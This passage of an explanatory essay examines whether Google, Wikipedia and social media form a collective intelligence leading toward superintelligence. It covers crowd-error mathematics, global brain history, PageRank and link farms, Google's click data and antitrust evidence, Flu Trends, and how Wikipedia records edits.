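# Search engines, wikis and social media as collective intelligence, and whether they lead to superintelligence

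## What collective intelligence means, and where the idea of a thinking network comes from

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems by combining its members' contributions. Juries, armies and scientific disciplines all have some of it. Since the 1990s the internet has made far larger and looser groups possible. The best known are the people whose links feed Google's search engine, the volunteers who write Wikipedia, and the members of social networks. Some writers see these systems together as one thinking network, and a few see that network as an early stage of superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields.

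An ordinary search combines the work of many people. Suppose somebody types "why do cats purr" into Google. Google orders the results partly by counting the links that people who ran websites made, over many years, to pages they found useful, and it gives more weight to links from popular pages. A Wikipedia article is probably high on the list. One volunteer started it, others added a paragraph on lions or corrected a date, and somebody took out a joke. Hardly any of these people knew each other, and none had this searcher in mind, but together they produced the answer the searcher reads.

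Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas (2009) opened *Harnessing Crowds* with Google and Wikipedia and defined collective intelligence as "groups of individuals doing things collectively that seem intelligent". The word "seem" makes this definition very permissive. A search engine and its users can qualify by what they get done, even if nothing in the system resembles a mind. Whether such a system is also an agent, with a picture of the world and goals of its own, is a separate and harder question. Malone and Bernstein's description in the *Handbook of Collective Intelligence* is a little tighter. The group's behaviour has to exhibit something like perception, learning, judgment or problem solving, and the members may be people, organisations or computer programs.

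Google and Wikipedia are also human-machine networks, systems in which people and computers both process information and pass results to one another. *Understanding Human-Machine Networks* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2015) excludes telephone, e-mail and television networks because their machines mostly carry messages unchanged. In a human-machine network, the machines must transform what passes through them, and people and machines together must achieve something neither could alone. The survey covers eight types of network, including search engines, social media and mass collaboration. People can contribute to such a network without meaning to, since many services collect data from anyone who uses them.

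Every such system needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual contributions into one result. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, treat it as a mathematical function that takes the members' judgments and returns one collective judgment. Averaging and majority voting are both aggregation rules. A group can follow a rule that nobody has announced or even knows, as animals do when they choose a direction of travel by each moving a little towards where they want to go.

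### Why combining judgments can work

The standard example of collective intelligence is a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's worksheets to correct several errors in the published account. The mean of the 787 usable guesses was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight, and the median (the middle guess when ranked by size) was 1,208 lb. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb.

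The mechanism is cancellation. Some people guess too high and others too low, and in an average the errors partly offset each other. How far they do so depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose n people each make an estimate, their errors centre on zero with a typical size (standard deviation) of s, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. If r is 0, one person's error gives no clue to another's. If r is 1, everybody is wrong in the same way. The variance of the group's average is then

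s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

and the square root of that is the average's typical error. The derivation, which appears in an appendix to *Hear Both Sides* (2026), is short. The variance of a sum adds up one term for every pair of people, counting each person paired with themselves. The n self-pairs contribute s² each, the n(n − 1) other pairs contribute rs² each, and dividing the total by n² gives the formula.

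If a single person's typical error, s, is 10, the average of 100 people's estimates has a typical error of 1 when their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average's typical error is about 3.3.

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

Adding people shrinks only the second term of the formula. The first term, r, stays the same, so no number of extra people can reduce the error below the level set by the errors they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, make the same point by equating a set of dependent sources with a smaller number of independent ones. At r = 0.1, an unlimited crowd is equivalent to ten independent people. This should temper any argument that infers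 the intelligence of the whole from the number of internet users.

The crowd's error of zero in guessing the ox's weight was partly luck. Even if the 787 guesses had been independent and unbiased, the typical error of their mean would have been about 2.2 lb, and with a correlation of just 0.01 between guesses it would have been about 6.6 lb. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) makes the broader criticism that much of the evidence for wise crowds consists of anecdotes like this one.

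A crowd can also be biased. If people guess 5 lb too high on average, the average of a very large crowd will be 5 lb too high. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, nevertheless found that combining judgments usually helps. They call a crowd wise if its weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than a member chosen at random, where more skilled members may have a higher chance of being chosen. When they re-analysed a sports betting experiment in which the members had systematic biases, the crowd was still wise in this sense, though not particularly accurate. A crowd can meet this definition without being anywhere near a superintelligence.

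The same paper identifies a better target than independence, which is a new member whose errors run opposite to everyone else's, much as an investor hedges with an asset that rises when the others fall. In practice, the pressure is mostly toward similar errors. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and others in which people's estimates became more alike when they could see each other's, and the crowd's performance could suffer. Most websites that collect opinions also display them, as likes, star ratings or view counts, so a correlation near zero is very unlikely there.

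The diversity prediction theorem states that the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If two people guess 90 and 110 when the truth is 100, the average squared error and the variance are both 100, so the group's error is zero. Enthusiasts for crowds often cite the theorem to claim that diversity itself produces accuracy, but as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) makes clear, it guarantees only that the group does no worse than its members do on average. Raising the variance can also increase the individual errors. Guesses of 80 and 120 are more diverse, but each is further from the truth, and the group's average is no more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) likewise argues that more diversity does not necessarily mean less error without some control on ability.

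### Averaging, selecting, building and dividing

Averaging is only one way to combine contributions, and it poorly describes how Wikipedia or science works. The formula above applies to averaging but fails, in different ways, for other methods.

Averaging works for questions with a numerical answer. In 2001–02 NASA asked volunteers to mark craters on photographs of Mars, and according to Malone and colleagues the averaged coordinates were as accurate as the work of expert scientists. But averages can be inconsistent when several numbers have to fit together. Dietrich and List imagine three economists who forecast output per worker, the number of workers, and total output. Each economist's figures are consistent, but their averages are not. The average forecasts of €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers imply a total output of €3,090 billion, while the average forecast of total output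 is about €3,016 billion. Medians and majority votes on logically connected statements can be inconsistent in the same way. The median is less sensitive to outliers, though. If one person guesses that an ox weighs a million pounds, the mean is badly distorted but the median barely changes.

Selecting means choosing among contributions that already exist. Shoppers do this when they vote on T-shirt designs, and Malone and colleagues also include Google's ranking, which they treat as a weighted vote with links as the votes. The result is one of the contributions rather than a blend, so it can be as good as the best contribution but no better. A group can also choose worse than a single good judge. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played "the World", whose moves were chosen by majority vote over the internet. Kasparov won, though he called it the hardest game he had ever played.

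In building, each person starts from what earlier people left. Wikipedia articles and scientific fields grow this way. Much of the coordination happens through stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects. In stigmergy, the traces one participant leaves in the shared work prompt the next participant to act, without direct communication. For example, a termite adds mud where it finds mud, and a Wikipedia editor who sees an unsourced sentence finds a source for it.

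Dependence between people is essential here, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *Social Media as Windows on the Social Life of the Mind*, uses this to challenge the usual account of wise crowds. He argues that if collective success came from independent guessing, science would progress faster if scientists stopped collaborating and reading each other's papers. This seems right, and it means that the limit that correlated errors place on averaging does not apply to everything a network can do, because people who correct one another can remove a shared error that averaging would have preserved.

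It is less clear what theory should replace averaging. Shalizi points to a 2004 result by Hong and Page, in which a group of weak but varied problem-solvers outperforms a group of individually stronger ones if they can pass candidate solutions to each other. The 2023 critique attacks the use of this theorem, so it is weak support for any large claim. Shalizi also notes that the model assumes away the difficulty of coordinating over time, and that the best form of organisation probably depends on the problem.

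Dividing labour gives different people different parts of a task. Malone and colleagues observe that each Wikipedia article is a collaboration, while Wikipedia as a whole is a collection of articles that stand on their own. A volunteer can write about Mongolian rivers without knowing anything about cats. Dividing labour lets a network hold far more than any one person could learn, but it does not cancel out errors. A mistake about a river stays until someone who knows better reads the page and corrects it.

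Knowledge spread among many people also needs to reach those who can use it. Microsoft once opened an internal prediction market, where employees traded shares whose price reflected the chance that a project would finish on time. Within minutes, the price implied a 1 percent chance. Managers had believed that everything was on schedule, even though people in the company already had information to the contrary. The project finished three months late.

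### From the World Brain to MIT's question

People have compared society to a living body since ancient times, but for a long time the comparison did not include a brain. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, reviews this history and presents the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer as the person who developed the idea of society as an organism most fully. Yet Spencer denied that society had anything like a brain. He wrote that in an animal one part specialises in feeling and thought, whereas in a society consciousness is spread through all the members.

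The comparison with a brain came from plans for universal libraries. In 1935 Paul Otlet, a Belgian pioneer of information science, imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could call up a passage on a personal screen from an armchair. From 1936 onwards the novelist H. G. Wells gave lectures on what he called a World Brain, a permanent world encyclopedia that a great number of workers would keep indexed and up to date. He thought microfilm could deliver it to any student anywhere, and he hoped that a shared understanding of the facts would bring world peace. His plan had a standing editorial organisation at its centre.

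The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin took a more mystical view and expected human minds to merge in a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the planet. The physicist Peter Russell popularised the idea in the early 1980s and coined the term "global brain". Some versions of this tradition rely on numerology. They argue that a new level of organisation must be close because the Earth has nearly 10 billion people and a brain has about 10 billion neurons. Heylighen dismisses the argument as a coarse analogy. Its neuron count is also too low, since the usual figure is nearer 100 billion.

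The World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee launched in 1991, gave the idea a technical basis. The global brain became the hypothesis that people and their networked computers together form one information-processing system that works like a brain, with nobody in charge. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen also proposed a way to make the web learn. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* explains it by analogy with Hebb's rule in neuroscience, under which neurons that fire in close succession become more strongly connected. If the same user visits two pages within a short interval, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears, and links that too few people use eventually disappear from view. Each reader's path therefore slightly rearranges the web for the next reader, which is another example of stigmergy. The method was easy to use on one server, but using it across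 the whole web required either a common standard or a vast central database of browsing behaviour. The FAQ concedes that a central database conflicts with the idea of a brain that nobody controls.

By 2010, Wikipedia had more than 3 million articles in English. Heylighen thought it was approaching the "world memory" of Otlet and Wells, a store of knowledge for people to consult, but was still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

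At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the management scholar Thomas Malone took a more practical approach to the subject. Peverill-Conti (2007), in *Collective Intelligence*, summarised a public discussion in October 2007 at which Malone set out the core research question of his Center for Collective Intelligence: how to connect people and computers so that together they "act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has ever done before". Malone's question implies that somebody has to design the connections and that the design may fail, whereas global brain writers describe something that is emerging by itself. He also said that evening that families, armies and countries have shown collective stupidity as well.

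### What "precursor" can mean

Malone's question sets a high standard, but a system could meet it on a handful of tasks, while superintelligence requires much more. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that greatly surpasses the best human minds in almost every area, from social skills to wisdom and creative work in science. His definition doesn't specify how the intellect is built, so networked computers could qualify. The claim that Google, Wikipedia and social media are a precursor of superintelligence might therefore mean several things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

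The claim that the network leads to superintelligence might mean that it is already an early, crude superintelligence. Bostrom's definition makes this hard to defend. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but he excluded them because they are not intellects and perform worse than a single brain in many fields. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That example is weaker against a search engine, which replies at once, but a defender of the claim still has to show that the network is a single intellect and that it performs well across many fields as well as operating at a large scale.

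Or the network might be a path to superintelligence, falling short today but able to improve until it qualifies. This is the hope behind the global brain, which Principia Cybernetica Web distinguishes from artificial intelligence (AI) research. AI research tries to build an independently intelligent system, while global brain research tries to amplify the intelligence that people and groups already have. Anyone who defends the path claim has to explain how the network could improve. Adding more users is not enough, as the correlation formula shows, so the improvement has to come from better ways of combining what people contribute.

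The weakest claim is that the network is a supplier. In this view, people's articles, links and posts are raw material for AI systems that engineers build by other means, and any superintelligence would be one of those systems, not the network. Tsvetkova and colleagues already noted in 2015 that machine learning depends crucially on large data sets that people generate and annotate. The supplier claim could be true even if the network had no intelligence of its own. Proof that an AI system learned from Wikipedia therefore supports this claim, but not the idea that Wikipedia and its editors were themselves on the way to superintelligence.

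## How Google turns links, clicks and queries into rankings

Google's search engine combines people's judgments mainly by selecting, that is, by ranking existing pages. The judgments come from website owners, who choose which pages to link to, and from searchers, who choose which results to click. Searchers' queries are also useful because they show what people want to know at that moment.

Google still relies on ordinary text matching. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* summarises the October 2023 testimony of Google's vice president of search in the US government's antitrust case against the company. Google copies web pages into an index, which held perhaps 400 billion documents in 2020. For every word, the index lists the pages on which it occurs. A search begins by finding the pages listed for all the words in the query, usually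 tens of thousands. Google then scores these pages using signals, which are measurements of a page such as its topic, quality or popularity, and keeps a few hundred. Machine-learning models adjust the scores of the remaining pages. One of these models takes so much computing power that Google runs it on only the top 20 or 30.

Nayak thought the words on the page were perhaps the most important signal for finding candidate pages. People's links and clicks matter most afterwards, when Google has to rank the thousands of pages that contain the right words.

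### Links as weighted votes

Early search engines ranked pages mostly by how well their text matched the query, for example by counting how often the query's words occurred. *PageRank* (Franceschet, 2010) explains that this method broke down because the web was so large and spammers could repeat a popular word as often as they liked. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page added PageRank, a score for a page's importance that did not depend on the query and was calculated entirely from links. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which they published that year, describes a prototype that covered at least 24 million pages.

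A page is important, on this account, if important pages link to it. The score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, n is the number of pages on the web, and d is a constant called the damping factor, which Brin and Page suggested setting at 0.85. The scores add up to 1. Each page splits 85 percent of its score equally among the pages it links to, so a link is worth more if it comes from a high-scoring page and less if that page links to many others. Each page's remaining 15 percent is split equally among all n pages.

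A page's PageRank is also the fraction of time that an imaginary "random surfer", who moves from page to page forever, would spend there. At each step the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. On average, the surfer follows between five and six links before each jump. Without the jumps, a surfer who reached a group of pages that link only to each other would never leave, and those pages would end up with the whole score. Pages with no outgoing links cause a similar problem, and the usual fix is to treat them as if they linked to every page.

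The definition is circular, since nobody can work out one page's score without knowing the scores of the pages that link to it. The solution is to start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the scores settle. Page, Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1998), in *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, used a web of three pages as an illustration. Page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Without damping the scores settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. It is easy to check that these values are stable. A sends half of its 0.4 to B and half to C. B passes its 0.2 to C, which now has 0.4, and C passes all of that to A. With damping at 0.85, and a starting score of one third for each page, the calculation goes like this:

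| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.199 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.395 | 0.218 | 0.387 |
| Final | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

Only one page links to page A, while two link to page C. The weighting still gives them nearly equal scores because A's single link comes from a high-scoring page that links to no other page.

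The method is practical for the real web because the scores settle after relatively few rounds. Page and colleagues reported that a database of 322 million links reached a reasonable accuracy in about 52. Each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly 0.85, the damping factor. Franceschet calculates that 43 rounds give three digits of accuracy and 142 give ten, whatever the size of the web. A damping factor nearer to 1 would give more weight to real links, but the calculation would take longer. Damping also guarantees a unique set of final scores, because the surfer can eventually reach any page from any other.

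The idea was older than the web. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin used the same circular definition to rank scientific journals by how often influential journals cited them, and sociologists had used similar calculations on social networks since around 1950. The supply of judgments was new in 1998. Millions of people had already made links for their own reasons, and a computer could collect them for free. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1* (Rodriguez and Pepe, 2009) describes PageRank, fairly it seems, as a division of labour in which people mark the value of pages in their own part of the web and the computer works out a global ranking from the marks.

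A psychological experiment suggests that PageRank's calculation is useful beyond the web. In *Google and the Mind* (2007), Griffiths, Steyvers and Firl applied PageRank to a network of words in which one word pointed to another if people tended to think of the second when they heard the first. They then asked people for the first word that came to mind beginning with a given letter. A word's PageRank predicted the answers better than its frequency in written English or the number of words pointing to it.

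Human memory and a search engine both have to predict which of many stored items will be useful, and in both cases it helps to know which items the important ones lead to. But two systems can share a good solution to a problem and be otherwise very different. Global brain writers might well read the finding as evidence that the web is a kind of memory, but the experiment measured the memories of individual people, with the computer scientists' formula as a model, and didn't test any property of the web.

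### Link farms

Because the formula rewards links, people have a reason to manufacture them. Suppose the owner of page B in the three-page web creates three empty pages that link only to B. No page links to the empty pages, but each gets a share of the random jumps, worth 0.025, and passes 85 percent of it to B. B's score rises from 0.215 to 0.230, even though nobody has improved the page and nobody else has added a link to it. The scores must still add up to 1, so A falls from 0.388 to 0.333 and C from 0.397 to 0.362.

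This farm is badly designed, though. B's only link goes to C, and C's only link goes to A, so most of B's gains pass to them. However many empty pages the owner adds, B's score stays below 0.246 and B never overtakes A. The owner would do better to remove the link to C and have B link back to the three empty pages. A random surfer who enters the farm can then leave only by jumping, so B's score rises to 0.431, while A's falls to 0.072 and C's to 0.056. Even the empty pages, at 0.147 each, now outrank A and C.

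Page and colleagues anticipated some of this. They thought PageRank would resist commercial manipulation fairly well, because to rank highly a page needs a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones, and buying links on important sites costs money. But when discussing where the random jumps should land, they also noted that someone could set up many sites all pointing at one target. They described the weakness correctly but underestimated how cheap websites would become.

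One defence is to change where the surfer's random jumps land. If the jumps in the six-page example went only to A, B and C, the first farm's empty pages would score zero and B would fall back to 0.215. Franceschet mentions that PageRank allows such a preferred list of pages. Google seems to have adopted something similar. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) quotes an internal document that describes PageRank as a signal of a page's "distance from a known good source". But a preferred list doesn't stop every farm. Under the same rule, the second farm would still lift B to 0.402, because A's genuine link would keep leading the surfer into the trap.

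Spammers adapted as well. According to *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, advertisers built huge sites of worthless text to appear in search results and show ads to visitors. One of Google's signals judged a page partly by how many others linked to it, and engineers had to develop new signals to rank better material above these "content farms". Google still uses PageRank, but now only as one input to a broader score for page quality.

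Link farms illustrate a general weakness of systems that aggregate people's actions, which is that people may act differently once they know what the system counts. Links in the 1990s were informative partly because the people who made them weren't trying to influence a search engine. Once people knew that links affected rankings, a link could be a recommendation, an advertisement or a fraud, and the formula can't distinguish between them.

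### What clicks add

Links have another limitation, which is that only people who run websites make them. Anyone who searches can click. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result, open the third and stay there, the third is probably the better page. Google began using this kind of evidence early. Its main system for doing so, Navboost, dates back at least to 2005, and slides from January 2016, Google's *Unified Click Prediction* (2023), report that reliance on clicks had grown steadily over the previous decade. (The later date is when the Justice Department released the slides as evidence.)

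Witnesses called Navboost a memorisation system and "just a giant table". For each query, it records how often people clicked on each page, with separate counts for different places and for phones and desktop computers. A related system called Glue does the same for everything else on the results page, such as maps, images and fact boxes. The District Court describes Glue's data as a "super query log". It includes the words of the query, the user's language, location and device type, the results Google displayed, and what the user did next, such as where the pointer hovered and how long the user stayed on the page.

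"We do not understand documents. We fake it," Google (2023) told employees in internal slides. The slides explained that the company watched how people reacted to documents and memorised their responses. An April 2015 presentation to Google's researchers compared ranking to choosing between doors. Its simplest method scores each door by how many people have gone through it, and Google's *Research* (2023) calls that one of the strongest signals for much of the company's search and advertising.

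These were presentations to colleagues, with jokes and stick figures, and they predate the large language models that Google now uses. They probably exaggerate how little the software understood even then. Still, they describe collective intelligence well. Nobody at Google had to know which page about purring was best, because earlier searchers had already found out.

Google has so much click data that expert opinion could not easily replace it. The company employs about 16,000 people around the world to rate search results, and their ratings are used to calculate its main measure of quality, the Information Satisfaction score. According to Search Engine Land, the 2016 slides compare about a million such ratings with about 100 billion clicks. In one example, people whose query began with "dr" wanted pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title more often than the ranking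 reflected. A set of 15,000 rated queries contained a couple of relevant cases, while the click records contained about a million.

Clicks are much weaker evidence when a query is rare. In testimony before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), one witness called each click "a little bit of a hint" and described a hypothetical user in Australia whose query had only three previous clicks, all from the United States. According to a Google document, rare queries make up about a third of all searches and 90 percent of all distinct queries. They are the one case where a larger crowd plainly helps, because a query that is rare on a small search engine may be common on a large one.

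The antitrust case depended partly on this advantage. In 2024 the District Court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and in 2025 it decided on remedies. Navboost uses 13 months of clicks and queries, and the court found that Microsoft's search engine Bing would need more than 17.5 years to collect as much. With different data, the estimate changes. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), by the plaintiffs' expert, includes a slide that gives more than 13 years, based on market shares for 2020. In a sample of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into the two search engines over a week, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

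The two sides' experts disagreed sharply about whether having more user data than Bing makes Google better. Google's expert, Edward Fox, started from Google's lead over Bing in the Information Satisfaction score, which was about 3.9 points. In Fox's experiment, retraining parts of Google's ranking system on less user data changed the score by only about 0.11 points, with a margin of error just as large. On these figures, the amount of user data explains about 3 percent of Google's lead. For scale, Nayak said that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

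Oard objected that the experiment retrained only six components, which Google had chosen for their effect on ordinary web links, and that Fox never said Glue was among them. The test also used a frozen copy of the search engine, which can't benefit from new clicks. The scoring favoured Google over Bing because it relied on judgments from Google's raters, which Google trains on and Bing does not. Engineers also study user behaviour to find what needs fixing, and a retraining experiment would miss any resulting improvements.

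Oard's argument is stronger, at least on how much we can conclude from the 3 percent figure. Fox measured what happens when Google has less user data, and we can infer little from that about what would happen if it had none. If returns diminish, the first billion clicks could be indispensable even though the last billion add almost nothing, which would be consistent with both experts' evidence. The court found that user data improved quality at every stage of search. Fox's result is still relevant to collective intelligence because it fits the correlation formula, in which more people add very little beyond some point.

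### How a ranking confirms itself

Unlike the visitors who guessed the weight of Galton's ox, searchers choose from a list that Google has already put in order. They tend to click near the top, so their clicks are biased toward pages that already ranked highly.

A search engine that ranks pages by counting clicks can keep a worse page on top, because more people look at the first result than the second. Suppose 1,000 people see two results for the same query, and everybody looks at the first but only half look at the second. Page X would satisfy 30 percent of the people who look at it, and page Y would satisfy 40 percent. If X starts on top, it gets 300 clicks and Y gets 200, so X stays on top. If Y starts on top, it gets 400 clicks and X gets 150, so Y stays on top. Y could climb from second place only if it satisfied more than twice the percentage that X did, so counting clicks corrects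 the order only when the lower page is much better.

Nayak recalled that Google ran into this problem with an early signal, which compared how often Google had shown a link with how often people clicked on it. For a query such as "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, yet the signal would keep reinforcing the existing order. A Google engineer then developed a version that took position into account. The Department of Justice blacked out the details, but the example shows how such a correction could work. If half the people look at the second result, Y's 200 clicks came from 500 people, or 40 percent, and X's 300 came from 1,000, or 30 percent. The correction recovers the true rates whichever page is on top, but it depends on a good estimate of how many people look at each position, which varies with the query and the size of the screen.

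This problem is worse for new pages. Navboost can't help a page until people click on it in the results, and they can't do that until Google shows it. The 2016 slides mention concerns about "grandfathering" and "discoverability", presumably meaning that old pages would keep ranking high because of their accumulated clicks while good new ones stayed hidden. New pages can still rank through the other signals, which depend on a page's text and links.

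People who see the same ranking share a source of error, so their clicks on the top result are not independent opinions that it is best. Ten thousand clicks can therefore make a ranking look far better supported than it is.

Even unbiased clicks would be a poor goal for ranking. According to the 2016 slides, a ranking built to attract clicks would promote pages with lurid headlines, whether or not the pages are any good, and appealing pages that have nothing to do with the query. Nayak said Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and are a poor measure of a good experience. This is one reason Google keeps human raters, even though they produce so few ratings. Google's documents also describe weaknesses in the raters, who may not understand technical queries, cannot judge how popular something is, and undervalue fresh results.

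### Queries as a sensor

Even before anybody clicks on a result, Google learns from queries which subjects its index should cover and how often to revisit a site for new material. Queries also reflect changes in the world. The District Court quotes a Google document that gives the example of "us open", which probably refers to golf in June and to tennis in September.

A version of Glue called Instant Glue picks up such changes quickly because it uses only the last 24 hours of behaviour, with a delay of about ten minutes. A 2018 slide that Oard reproduced gives an example. People who type "nice pictures" usually want attractive photographs, but on the day of the attack in Nice, France, most of them wanted news. Instant Glue was designed to remove the ordinary photographs from the results. It could respond to the change in what thousands of people were looking for without anyone at Google having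 to know about the attack.

If queries can reveal a change in the meaning of "nice", they might also reveal an epidemic. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to test this. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi, Patel and colleagues, 2009) described how it worked. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive one or two weeks late. People often search for symptoms before they see a doctor, and Google has the search data immediately.

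The researchers took 50 million of the most common queries and tested each of them separately, to see how closely its ups and downs had followed the CDC's figures in past years. They combined the 45 best into a single number, Q, the share of all searches that used one of those queries. They then fitted the model

logit(I) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(Q)

where I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness and b₀ and b₁ are constants estimated from past data. The logit of a share x is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), a standard way of keeping predicted shares between 0 and 1. The model did very well at first. On data that the researchers had held back for testing, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions, and they were available about a day after the searches.

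Google Flu Trends then missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring rather than in the usual season, and Google revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy, King and colleagues, 2014) found that it later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Projecting the CDC's figures forward, even when they were three weeks old, gave better predictions than Flu Trends did.

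Part of the explanation is that the researchers had tested 50 million queries against only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance and others because they follow the same season. The phrase "high school basketball" correlated well with flu because Americans play basketball in winter. The team removed obvious cases like this, but other queries can track winter less obviously. Such queries would also explain why the model failed when flu arrived in spring.

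People's reasons for searching changed as well. News reports about a bad flu season make healthy people search for flu, and the model could not distinguish their searches from those of sick people. Google also kept changing its search engine. Lazer and colleagues point to changes that suggested further search terms to users and that listed possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms. Both could increase the number of flu-related searches even if no more people were infected. Google had commercial reasons for these changes, unrelated to measuring flu.

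Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Despite the failure, queries did contain information about disease, since Lazer and colleagues got better results by combining Flu Trends with the CDC's delayed figures than by using either alone. The search data was useful as long as it kept being corrected with data from outside the search engine. Google uses human raters to correct its click data in the same way.

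### What people contribute and what engineers decide

Very little of what people contribute to Google is meant for Google. People who link to a page know that the link is public and probably mean it as a recommendation to readers, but few think of it as a vote in a ranking. Paid raters and shop owners who send Google their opening hours contribute knowingly. So do site owners who rewrite their pages, although they do it to raise their own ranking.

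Most searchers probably do not know that Google may treat a pause, a scroll or a quick return to the results page as an opinion on the results. A tutorial by the U.S. Department of Justice lists queries, clicks and their duration, hovers, scrolls and location among the data that Google collects, and quotes an internal description of Google as "a mechanism for transferring knowledge from each user to those who follow". One Google presentation told staff not to discuss the use of clicks in search "except on a need-to-know basis". This secrecy may have protected the company from lawsuits and the rankings from manipulation, but it also kept searchers from learning what they were contributing to.

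People who don't realise that their clicks count as votes have no reason to vote strategically, so their clicks are a more honest signal, as links were before website owners learned that links affected rankings. But the same ignorance prevents searchers from discussing or correcting what the system concludes from their clicks. Unlike a Wikipedia editor, who can see a mistaken edit and undo it, a searcher can't see the table that records a mistaken click.

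Software can record that somebody stayed on a page for two minutes, but engineers decide whether to treat that as a sign of interest or confusion. Another set of slides, by Google (2023), describes this work as translating logged events into guesses about which parts of the results were good or bad, and as a topic of continuous research over many years. The engineers also chose the damping factor and, in 2017, cut the click history that Navboost uses from 18 months to 13. They step in when they think the combined signals have produced an unacceptable answer. After reports that a page denying the Holocaust was the top result for "did the Holocaust occur", Google changed its system so that reliable pages came first, a decision that click data could not settle because it concerns what a search engine ought to do.

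Google's decisions about ranking are partly a response to what is on the web, but they also influence what people put there. When phones became popular, Google told website developers that it would rank mobile-friendly sites highly in searches from phones, which gave them a strong reason to redesign their sites.

In the 2025 opinion, the court wanted to give rivals the data that Google had gained through its illegal contracts but not Google's inventions, so it had to separate the users' contribution from the engineers'. It ordered Google to share the raw click-and-query data behind Glue and RankEmbed, a machine-learning model that matches queries with pages by meaning. It refused to make Google share its quality and popularity scores. The court compared a top-level signal to a pyramid with many layers of smaller signals, where a few of the lower layers might come from users and the rest was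 engineering. The court drew this distinction for legal purposes and admitted that its evidence about popularity was thin, but the distinction suggests that users and software both contribute substantially to Google's results.

The balance between the two may be shifting. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, and it gave better results, especially on rare queries with few recorded clicks. Nayak said in 2025 that Google's machine-learning models had been using less and less user data, and that the company was rethinking search from the ground up, with a bigger role for large language models. He had earlier said that handing everything over to such systems was risky because they would be hard to control. They also need a continuing supply of data on human behaviour. A model trained on last month's searches has no data on this morning's news, so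 Google has to keep retraining RankEmbed on newer searches and clicks.

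## How Wikipedia turns edits into articles

Anyone can remove a poor sentence from Wikipedia in seconds, but a searcher can't take back a mistaken click that Google has recorded. Wikipedia editors mostly build on each other's contributions. This works only if later editors find earlier mistakes and have some way to decide what counts as a mistake.

### From saving an edit to keeping it

Suppose a reader of the article on purring adds a sentence about cheetahs and saves the page. On most pages of the English Wikipedia, the next visitor sees the change without anyone having to approve it. *Stigmergic Coordination in Wikipedia* (Rezgui and Crowston, 2018) describes how the software records edits. Each save creates a new version of the page, and a public revision history lists nearly every version with its time, its editor, the size of the change and an optional comment. Another page, called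 a diff, compares two versions line by line, so someone checking the article can find the new sentence without rereading the whole article.

An editor interested in purring can add the article to a watchlist, which shows recent changes to the pages the editor follows. Other volunteers patrol a log of recent changes to the whole site. Software also scores edits. ORES, the service that Rezgui and Crowston used, classifies each edit as probably damaging or probably in good faith.

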